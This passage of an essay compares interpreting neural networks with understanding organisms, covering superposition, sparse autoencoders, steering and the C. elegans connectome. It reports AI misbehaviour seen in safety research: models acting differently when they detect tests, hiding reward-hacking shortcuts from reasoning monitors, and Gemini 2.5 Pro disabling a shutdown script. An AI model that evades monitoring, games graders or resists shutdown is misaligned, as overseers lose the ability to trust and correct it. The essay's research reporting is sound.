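The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures come from different models and different tests. The 1.7 per cent matches a test on GPT-2 that 5,203 of 307,000 units passed. A unit passed if a short AI-written explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in its activity. Cammarata acknowledges that his 90 per cent figure depends on how much he counts weak activations and on what he regards as one job.

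Several researchers were unconvinced. Christopher Potts, who has defended interpretability against its sceptics, called the essay little more than a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be roughly right, because someone who can name the job of nearly every unit may still not know how the units work together.

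*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, finds that explanations are often incomplete, that the methods can scale poorly, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. It describes these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, which is compatible with understanding neural networks in five years or in thirty.

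## The case that neural networks are harder to understand than organisms

Biologists have had some advantages that interpretability researchers lack. Most connections in a brain are short, and its cells come in recognisable types. The worm whose wiring diagram came out in 1986 has only 302 neurons, and its species will barely change during any biologist's career. The worm also doesn't work out that it is in an experiment and change its behaviour. If these advantages helped biologists more than poor access to their subjects held them back, neural networks could take longer to explain than organisms have.

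### How superposition works

If every feature had its own unit, a researcher could list the features by listing the units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to find out when features don't each get their own unit. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important, stored them as directions at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

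The network reads a feature back by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. If the corners are labelled A to E and only A is present, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far corners. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets anything negative to zero, only A remains. But if A and C are both present at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while B, which lies between them, reads 0.62. After the subtraction, the network detects B, which is absent, and misses both A and C. When each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, A and C coincide only 1 per cent of the time, so storing more features can be worth the occasional error.

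Large models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how much they interfere, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they are identical. In 10,000 dimensions, only 10,000 directions can all be at exact right angles. Suppose we accept cosines between −0.1 and 0.1, or angles between about 84 and 96 degrees. *Blessing of dimensionality* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2018) gives the chance that two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine outside ±ε as at most 2exp(−dε²/2). Here that is 2e<sup>−50</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>22</sup>. N directions make about N²/2 pairs, so we should expect at most N²e<sup>−50</sup> pairs that interfere too much. This reaches a single pair when N is e<sup>25</sup>, so there is room for roughly 70 billion nearly separate directions instead of 10,000. The general formula for this number is exp(dε²/4).

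The formula is no use for small models. At 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2, it gives about 7 directions, even though 768 perpendicular ones exist. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) uses computer-generated sets of directions to estimate that the achievable number at that width is between 1,000 and 100,000. The formula also counts the directions available, not the ones a network uses, and real models don't spread their representations evenly. Luisto found that the vectors GPT-2 uses for different words have an average cosine of 0.27.

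Still, superposition would weaken one of the optimists' main arguments, that researchers start with a complete parts list. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be simulating much larger ones in which every feature has its own unit. If so, that list covers only the smaller network, and researchers still have to find the parts of the larger one.

Geneticists have a similar problem with pleiotropy, where one gene has several seemingly unrelated effects, and *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that each field might learn from the other. In phenylketonuria, faults in a single gene can damage the brain and lighten the hair. But the gene has a single function, to make an enzyme that processes a particular amino acid, and both effects follow when the enzyme fails. The unit that responds to cats and cars is more like this gene if Cammarata is right that it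 detects a V shape, and researchers then have an easier task. If superposition is the right explanation, the unit has no single function to discover. Brains may be no easier to understand in this respect, since Sharkey and colleagues cite studies of biological neurons that also respond to several kinds of thing.

### How well sparse autoencoders undo it

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, the tool that found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, to undo superposition. It is hard to tell how well they work because nobody has an independent list of a real model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

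Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical use. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that they did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. The team made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could match them at jobs such as spotting poor-quality data. However, a probe can find only what somebody has thought to look for. Autoencoders might reveal features that nobody expected, which these comparisons don't measure.

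Heap and colleagues reported a result that looks even worse. Autoencoders combined with automated descriptions seemed to work as well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* attributes this mostly to the descriptions, which should improve as AI models get better at writing specific ones. That may be right, but it would not explain the 9 per cent.

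Some of the failures may come from assumptions built into sparse autoencoders. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard versions treat the concepts at each word as independent of those at earlier words. In the language models tested, the preceding 500 words and word fragments accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variation in an activation. An autoencoder that ignores this can split one smoothly varying property into many separate features. The paper's alternative method separates the part of an activation that can be predicted from context from the part that is new. It correctly handled sentences that at first mislead readers about their grammar, which existing autoencoders handled poorly. It is too early to say how much more of a model this method will explain, but the results suggest that researchers can recover more than they have so far.

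### Wiring without costs or cell types

Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so most connections in a brain are between nearby cells. This helps biologists, because neighbouring cells often have related functions. Biologists can also sort neurons into types by shape, chemistry and active genes, and what they learn about one cell often applies to the rest of its type. For example, they group the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans into 118 classes.

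In a neural network, distance doesn't make some connections harder to form than others, and most layers connect every unit to every output of the layer before. A single set of connections in GPT-3, a language model from 2020, links 12,288 numbers to 49,152 units through about 600 million weights. The units all follow the same formula, so a researcher can't sort them by appearance. Their positions don't help either, because shuffling the units within the layer, along with their weights, wouldn't change what the network computes.

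Some of biology's methods are hard to apply to neural networks. Systems biologists have learned a lot from motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in networks of genes that switch each other on and off. As *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* points out, many methods for studying motifs assume that most possible connections are absent, which is not true of a typical neural network.

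But densely wired networks can still have structure. The same note describes distinctive patterns of weights in the later layers of image networks, which it likens to tissues, and components that specialise in a task as brain regions do. One motif can simplify circuits in early vision by as much as 50 times. Some newer designs are also less densely connected in practice. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, Gemini 2.5 models send each token, a word or piece of a word, through only some of their parameters. Developers could go further and penalise connections during training, which would push the network towards sparser wiring. Biologists cannot do that to a brain, though the penalty might make the network less capable.

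### Bigger specimens, replaced more often

A neural network's weights correspond to connections rather than neurons, so they should be compared with the worm's roughly 7,000 connections. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, 25 million times as many. Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, has about a trillion. Many leading developers no longer publish the figure. A human brain, however, has about 100 trillion connections. Size is therefore a reason to expect a large network to be harder to understand than a worm, but not harder than a human brain.

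Larger networks can also have more kinds of parts. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* reports detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture in every image network its author had studied. In some of the largest, several more specialised detectors had replaced the general one. Researchers then have more to explain, but already understanding the general detector helps them understand the specialised ones.

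Google's releases in 2026 illustrate how quickly AI companies replace their models. In July, *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (9to5Google, 2026) reported that Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners and had not yet released it. On 30 September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the next generation.

A new model may also work differently from the old one. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, from September 2026, cites a news report that OpenAI is using recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. The model could then do more of its reasoning without writing it as readable text, although this had not caused a visible problem in OpenAI's Astra model.

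A safety check has to cover each new model. How much work researchers must repeat depends partly on whether findings carry over from one network to the next. Even if they don't, researchers could apply a largely automated method to each release. This favours automated tools over the prolonged study of one specimen, which has served biologists well.

### Models that react to study

Recording a network's activations does not disturb the network, whereas an electrode can damage the tissue around it. But a language model can often detect from its input that somebody is testing it. In Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, Gemini's reasoning sometimes explicitly described a situation as contrived. Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it detected this, typically because it treated the test as a puzzle with an unconventional solution or a simulation without consequences. So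 researchers can't assume that a bad result in a test understates the problem, even though people often expect a model to behave better when it detects a test.

Models also reason about who might be checking their work. In an example from OpenAI, a model had instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. In its written reasoning, it considered using code anyway, noted that a monitor might see the code run, and decided to obey. A test of instruction-following would have recorded a success, but the reasoning suggests that the model might have disobeyed without a monitor.

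Written reasoning is useful evidence only if training has not taught the model to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this seems to have happened by accident. A penalty for shortcuts, such as satisfying a grader without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent over the run. If the 26 per cent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

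In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although both experiments were small and neither produced a model that Google released. It also suggests the obvious remedy of not training on the reasoning, but this is hard to ensure because developers can do it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such accidents at Anthropic and warns that later models could partly inherit the habit if developers use the affected models' reasoning to start their training.

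Interpretability researchers can get around some of these difficulties in a way that biologists can't. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested. Activation steering, adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, worked better there than more complicated methods. Researchers can weaken a model's representation of being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes, whereas a biologist can't easily stop an animal from noticing that it is in a laboratory.

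### What gets worse with scale

Doubling a network's width quadruples the number of weights between two fully connected layers. It also squares the number of features that can fit, according to the formula for random directions, so going from 10,000 dimensions to 20,000 would raise that number from 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> to about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Superposition could grow much more slowly, because storing features that don't help with a network's task wouldn't improve its performance. More capable models will probably be better at detecting when they are being tested, though none of the results above compares models of different sizes. Turnover depends on how often companies release models, not on how large the models are, so it would get worse if AI sped up the companies' research.

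Better tools could remove much of the difficulty caused by superposition and size, if they found features reliably and ran without people. They would also make turnover matter less. Dense wiring may instead require training networks differently, because no tool can find cell types that a network does not have. Better tools could make concealment worse if developers misused them to penalise a model for bad intentions found in its activations. Training might then favour intentions that the tools could not detect, much as the penalty at Google favoured shortcuts that the model did not mention.

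## The case that partial understanding is enough

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask how long full understanding will take. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, would welcome a complete explanation of a neural network but thinks interpretability can be useful without one. Hendrycks and Hiscott, whose essay dismissed the field's record, think researchers who build explanations up from individual units are working at the wrong level.

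### Treatment before mechanism

In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to be "the biology of AI". Biologists have achieved a great deal even though organisms may be too complicated for anyone ever to understand fully, and Nanda hopes interpretability researchers can do the same with neural networks.

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, shows how far medicine can get without knowing how a drug works. In 1949, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that it helped patients with mania. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (Belmaker, 2025) recounts that Cade had treated only about a dozen people and that his theory, which involved uric acid, was completely false. Cardiologists then recommended lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to heart patients as a substitute for table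 salt, and many died of lithium poisoning.

A better measuring instrument made lithium safe to use, without a better theory of how the drug works. Flame spectrometry made it easy to measure the lithium in a patient's blood, and the Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou found by experiment which levels were safe. The first signs that lithium prevents relapses came in 1963, and Schou published a controlled trial in 1970. In 1980 researchers showed that lithium inhibits one enzyme, and in 1996 they showed that it inhibits another (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025, *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*). After 75 years, nobody has fully explained how it works.

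The controlled trial came 21 years after Cade's report, but after 75 years there is still no causal account. Judging biology only by its explanations therefore leaves out much of what it has achieved.

### The pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team announced that it had given up near-complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team said it was disappointed by the progress of such work, including its own. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for a goal on future ones. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. The team tries the simplest methods first and wants its work to be useful within about ten years.

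Its main example is Anthropic's use of activation steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on Anthropic's existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference from its activations during the tests. The measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda said in a talk that month that ambitious reverse engineering had been essentially no use here. The researchers had no causal account of how the model recognises a test, but they still avoided being badly misled by the 0 per cent result.

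The 8 per cent is less certain than it looks, because the subtracted direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour. If it did, the researchers may have caused some of the bad behaviour they thought they were revealing. Nanda's team mentions this possibility but doubts that it happened. A causal account of what the direction does would help to establish whether it did.

In another of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when its instructions said to allow the shutdown. The team concluded from the model's written reasoning, without needing to look at its activations, that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

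Nanda's team suspects that networks have some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team's successes so far have come from studying the readable structure, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained.

### The ambitious programme

Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking only for himself, defended the older goal four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values each time it runs. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from current models. A safety method is more likely to keep working if researchers understand why it works, or they may at least see in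 advance that it will fail.

Gao would count an explanation as successful if researchers could replace a feature's real activations with the ones it predicts without making the model perform worse. He also wants proof that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. On the strictest versions of these tests, every existing method scores zero. His next big target is an "interpretable GPT-1", a fully explained equivalent of OpenAI's 2018 language model. Nanda's team would judge even an interpretable GPT-1 by what it allowed people to do, while the Sonnet 4.5 result would hardly count as progress on Gao's tests.

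*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence for Gao's approach. The researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so each unit had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers could interpret one in roughly a day.

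One of these circuits determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 symbols but only 0.02 over 100, so the researchers expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The causal account of the circuit led directly to an unusual input on which the model fails, which is what a safety tester would want.

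However, these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret the most advanced models fully in this way. Even in the small models, most of the weights are still unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled non-zero weights, had an AI write a short description of when each one matters, and checked the descriptions on new text. About 15 per cent of the weights in the OpenAI model passed, compared with 0.4 per cent in a small ordinary model. The descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

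A commenter on Gao's post objected that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that being certain of even one answer about it would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The commenter asked how Gao's programme would differ from the pragmatic one if he settled for less certainty. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible, and Nanda's team thinks ambitious work should continue as one bet among several. The two sides disagree mainly about what the next researcher to join the field should work on.

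That choice could still matter a great deal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post from 2026, argues that when researchers compete on practical tasks, work that scores well survives whether or not it explains anything. The post counts Anthropic's natural language autoencoders as failures both as practical tools and as explanations, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description and the descriptions may be false. This seems too harsh, since the tool helped Anthropic find out why Claude Opus 4.6 was replying in the wrong language.

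### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott have a more basic objection to the ambitious programme. They think AI researchers should look for higher-level patterns, as other scientists do. Meteorologists predict the weather from such patterns instead of tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and most psychologists use them to explain a person's behaviour instead of adding up the contribution of each neuron. But meteorologists also use mechanisms, such as warm air rising and water vapour condensing. The comparison is a good reason not to explain a network one weight at a time, but it doesn't rule out explaining it by larger parts.

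They also doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If someone could, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. This is a convincing argument against paragraph-length explanations, but explanations can be longer. Mechanics use long manuals and read only the pages they need. Some of those terabytes also store facts, and someone can explain how the model works without listing them all.

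In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts responds to the claim that explanations of complex systems inevitably become too complex to use. He points out that biologists study harder systems and seem undaunted, and says AI researchers should be as ambitious. This encourages researchers more than it rebuts the claim, and Potts accepts that current methods may not be good enough.

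Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as an alternative, which Hendrycks helped to develop. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) takes the idea from a dispute in neuroscience. Some neuroscientists explain thought by the connections between individual neurons, while others explain it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues take the second approach.

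To find a direction for honesty, for example, they give a model pairs of prompts that are alike except that one asks for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one. They record the activations for each prompt, subtract one set from the other, and find the direction v along which these differences vary most. They can then score any new activation r by how far it extends along that direction:

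r · v = r<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>

Zou and colleagues look for a direction in a model's internal activations that points towards honesty. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough to find one. A high score along this direction suggests that the model is being honest. To make the model more honest, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations, which also tests whether the model uses the direction. With such methods, they raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

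The Sonnet 4.5 researchers used almost the same technique, so someone can find it useful without agreeing that mechanisms are out of reach. Hendrycks and Hiscott support the claim that they are out of reach by noting that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. That may only mean that networks have spare capacity, which wouldn't make their mechanisms impossible to explain.

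Their best argument is that any compressed explanation loses edge cases, which are often the dangerous ones. But this counts against representation engineering at least as much, because an honesty score reduces thousands of numbers to one. If a model deceives people in a way that the original prompts didn't cover, the score may not change. The bracket circuit suggests that researchers find edge cases by studying a model in more detail.

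### Finding a rare behaviour before release

Companies have to decide whether each new model is safe to release, and they can't wait 75 years. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on such a decision, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working. In August 2025, he could not name a case in which interpretability had made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for instance, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used its internals to fix it. The Sonnet 4.5 audit comes closer to the success he was looking for.

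Lithium is a poor guide to deciding whether to release a language model. Doctors could try it on many patients before they trusted it, and it doesn't act differently because a patient is in a trial, whereas a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Even if it doesn't, testers can easily miss a rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. Testers who run 10,000 realistic conversations have a 99 per cent chance of missing it, and they would need about 3 million for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If a billion people then have one conversation each, it will happen about 1,000 times. A company can correct an ordinary fault after release, much as doctors learned to control the dose of lithium, but a later correction doesn't help if a single occurrence does irreversible harm.

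Interpretability could help if it revealed a dangerous intention before the model acted on it. Wiblin summarises Nanda's hope as detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time. One check would then detect a randomly chosen concept 81 per cent of the time. Repeating the check could raise that towards 90 per cent but not above it, because the method can't detect the remaining concepts at all. Wiblin worries that deception might be in the part that nobody understands. Nanda agrees that no method will be reliable enough alone and wants to combine several imperfect safeguards. This works well if they fail for different reasons, but a model that recognises tests might get past several of them at once.

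Partial understanding can also make people think they have removed a danger when they haven't. In Nanda's example, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to work, and the model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Later work suggested that the researchers had drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Developers who try to remove knowledge of biological weapons in a similar way may only suppress it, and anyone with the model's weights could quite easily undo that.

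## The worm whose wiring has been known since 1986

Caenorhabditis elegans, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, comes up in nearly every discussion of how long neural networks will take to understand. Biologists published a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody can yet simulate the whole animal. Some people conclude that even a complete wiring diagram adds very little understanding, though many of the biologists who work on the worm think they have learned a great deal from this one.

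### From the map to a reflex

Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, chose the worm because it was small and simple. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* recounts that in the 1970s he and his colleagues began preserving worms, slicing them thinly and photographing the slices through an electron microscope. They drew the connections by hand with coloured pencils. In 1986 they published a nearly complete map, with about 7,000 connections.

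The 1986 map covered most of the worm's wiring, but it was a composite of several worms and had a major gap in the nerve cord that runs along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) added new electron-microscope reconstructions more than twenty years later.

The wiring diagram immediately let biologists use the number and type of each neuron's connections to classify it as a sensory neuron, a motor neuron that controls muscles, or an interneuron that links the two. Each group makes up about a third of the total.

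In the 1980s Martin Chalfie, a postdoctoral researcher in Brenner's laboratory, used the wiring to explain a reflex. A worm moves backwards when touched on the head and forwards when touched on the tail. Chalfie combined the wiring diagram with earlier findings and predicted that one set of interneurons produced the forward movement and another set the backward movement. He then destroyed those neurons with a laser, and the results confirmed his predictions.

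People who cite the worm as a failure seldom mention this account. It is causal, because Chalfie identified the steps between touch and movement and tested them by intervention. It also came at about the same time as the map, so for this behaviour the first two milestones arrived almost together.

In a debate at Columbia University, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon granted that people had built many elegant experiments on the connectome but said that it "by itself has not explained anything". Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, rejects the idea that nobody knows how its brain works. She told Scientific American that the connectome had helped researchers learn much of what they know about the worm's rapid behaviours, and that her laboratory consults the wiring diagrams for every experiment. Other researchers have used the connectome to study how worms mate,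 lay eggs and respond to temperature and chemicals. One group found four neurons that respond to light, although the worm lives in dark soil.

Movshon and Bargmann disagree less than it seems, because he was talking about the connectome alone and she meant the connectome combined with other experiments. She also limited her claim to rapid behaviours. Scott Emmons, who mapped the male worm's tail, says anything more complex than a quick reflex involves networks that researchers can't interpret at a glance. Chalfie could follow a fairly short path from touch to movement, but a decision that depends on dozens of neurons influencing one another has no such path.

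### What the wiring diagram leaves out

Oliver Hobert, another worm researcher, compares the connectome to a road map, which shows where cars can drive but not when or where they are driving. The connectome's most basic omissions are the strength of each connection and its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Suppose neuron A excites both B and C, and B also connects to C. Activity in A will make C fire strongly if B excites C, but C may hardly respond if B inhibits it, and the wiring diagram doesn't show which is the case.

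The worm's head contains 188 neurons with about 3,250 connections between them. If each connection could be either excitatory or inhibitory, there would be 2<sup>3,250</sup> possible combinations, or roughly 10<sup>978</sup>. Biologists can rule out most of these by checking which genes are active in each cell, but this sometimes misleads them. For example, a neuron called AFD releases a chemical that can inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a second chemical.

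The map doesn't show timing either, so a fast connection looks the same as a slow one. It also doesn't show how connections change. A worm can learn that a certain temperature means food without growing any new neurons, so it must be adjusting connections it already has.

Neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, can change which circuit a neuron belongs to. In crabs and lobsters, for example, about 30 neurons control the stomach. Some of them drive the rhythm of one part of the stomach but can join the circuit that drives another part when certain neuromodulators are present. Something similar happens in the worm. Scientific American's *Worm Brains, Decoded like Never Before* describes a 2023 MIT study that tracked more than 150 neurons in moving worms. About a third of them had no fixed relationship to behaviour and changed their signalling when the researchers stressed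 the worm with a hot laser.

Finally, some signals don't travel along the wiring. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any cell with the right receptor. Biologists call this extrasynaptic signalling because it bypasses synapses, the contacts where one neuron passes signals to another. In a 2023 map of these "wireless" links, the average neuron has more of them than synaptic links.

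### Simulations without the data

Researchers have been trying to simulate the worm since at least 1991, when Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös modelled how it crawls. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher working on a new simulation, describes later attempts. Two teams published more ambitious plans in the late 1990s, but neither plan was carried out. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. The group didn't know how strong the connections were, so it used machine learning to find values that made the virtual worm react like a real one. Since the values were chosen to produce that reaction, the reaction doesn't show that they were correct.

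Others took bigger shortcuts. According to the 2014 blog post *We Haven’t Uploaded Worms*, the builder of a worm-controlled robot apparently just set every connection to +1 or −1.

The best-known attempt to simulate the worm is OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began with a New Year's resolution on Twitter in 2010. Its members modelled the worm's muscles and the physics of its movement, and started to compile what little was known about the electrical properties of its neurons. In 2015 its coordinator, Stephen Larson, said the project was only 20 to 30 per cent of the way to where it needed to be. Asterisk reports little progress since then towards a realistic simulation of the brain, and attributes this to a lack of data. For decades, researchers could measure the electrical properties of neurons only by placing electrodes on them by hand, about three neurons at a time.

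David Dalrymple, then at MIT, planned to collect the missing data by using optogenetics to stimulate neurons in living worms thousands of times and recording how the rest of the nervous system responded. In 2011 he wrote that he expected to finish within two or three years and would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 retrospective, reports that he put the chance of a complete functional simulation at 76 per cent by June 2014 and 99.8 per cent by the start of 2020.

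Someone who is 99.8 per cent sure should be wrong only once in 500 times. Dalrymple left the project in 2012, partly because he lacked funding, and nobody else ran his experiment in the following years. His forecast is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about reverse engineering, but it is little evidence of how hard the worm is to understand once somebody has the data. He replied in the comments under *Whole Brain Emulation* that he still hadn't found a published study that combined whole-brain recording with controlled stimulation of single cells, both of which he thought a working model would need.

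### Stimulating one neuron at a time

By then, worm researchers were already arguing about how much the wiring mattered. A colour code for neurons, introduced in 2021, let them recognise each cell in a recording of the whole brain and compare its activity with the connectome. They found no correlation between the two. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that some neuroscientists refused to believe this, while others saw it as the natural difference between hardware and software. But these recordings showed only which neurons were active together, not which ones influenced the others.

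In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how stimulating one neuron affects others. They bred worms whose neurons fire under purple light and glow when active. They held each worm still, aimed a beam at one neuron for a fraction of a second, and watched the other neurons in the head. They moved on to another neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm. At that rate, 113 worms allow at most about 9,000 stimulations.

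The team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough for the team to call the pair functionally connected. The signal might have travelled directly, through other neurons or outside the wiring. The 6 per cent is a minimum, because the statistical test was strict and there was too little evidence to judge many pairs either way.

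The wiring partly predicted the results. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell as the path between them got longer. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no functional connection.

To find out what the wiring predicted overall, Randi and colleagues built a computer model of the head. They used the number of contacts between two neurons as the strength of the connection, inferred the signs from gene activity, and made standard assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with those of real worms, using a measure called R<sup>2</sup>:

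R<sup>2</sup> = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average response for every pair, without using the wiring, scores 0. The model scored below 0, even after the team scaled its predictions to fit the measurements as well as possible.

Wrong guesses about the strength and sign of connections might have explained this, so the team fitted both to the measurements, using only connections on the map. The predictions improved but were still poor. The team then tested mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides in the usual way. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better than those of normal worms, though still not well. This suggests that signals sent outside synapses caused part of the mismatch.

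One example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few, weak outgoing connections. The model predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on three other types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces. The team identified 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate entirely outside the wiring. Across the experiment, some signals of this kind took effect in less than a second.

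The genetic changes made the worms sluggish, so their brains may not work quite normally. The team also never stimulated several neurons together, and the model's assumptions about timing could be wrong. But the silent connections and RID's unexpected influence don't depend on the model, so the wiring diagram omits things that matter.

### The true wiring against scrambled wiring

Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, which ran this experiment, has since used the data in two ways. First, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested whether the two maps at least have the same broad organisation. They used an algorithm to sort the 188 head neurons into communities, groups with similar patterns of connection. The wiring diagram divided into 20 communities and the signalling map into six. The two groupings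 had little overlap, scoring about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, was the clear exception. It has only two connections to the rest of the nervous system and formed its own community in both maps. The most highly connected neurons also mostly differed between the maps, apart from one pair involved in moving backwards.

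On this evidence, a researcher who looks for clusters and hubs in the wiring will learn little about how signals flow. Matthew Creamer, Leifer and others in the laboratory got a much better result by calculating the flow. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint from 2024, they describe a model in which the activity of every neuron at one moment depends on the activity of the neurons wired to it a moment earlier:

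x<sub>t+1</sub> = Ax<sub>t</sub> + stimulation + noise

Here x<sub>t</sub> lists the activity of all the neurons at time t, and A is a table of connection strengths. The researchers fixed an entry in A at zero wherever the connectome has no connection and fitted the other entries to the recordings. They then predicted what stimulation would do in worms they hadn't used for fitting.

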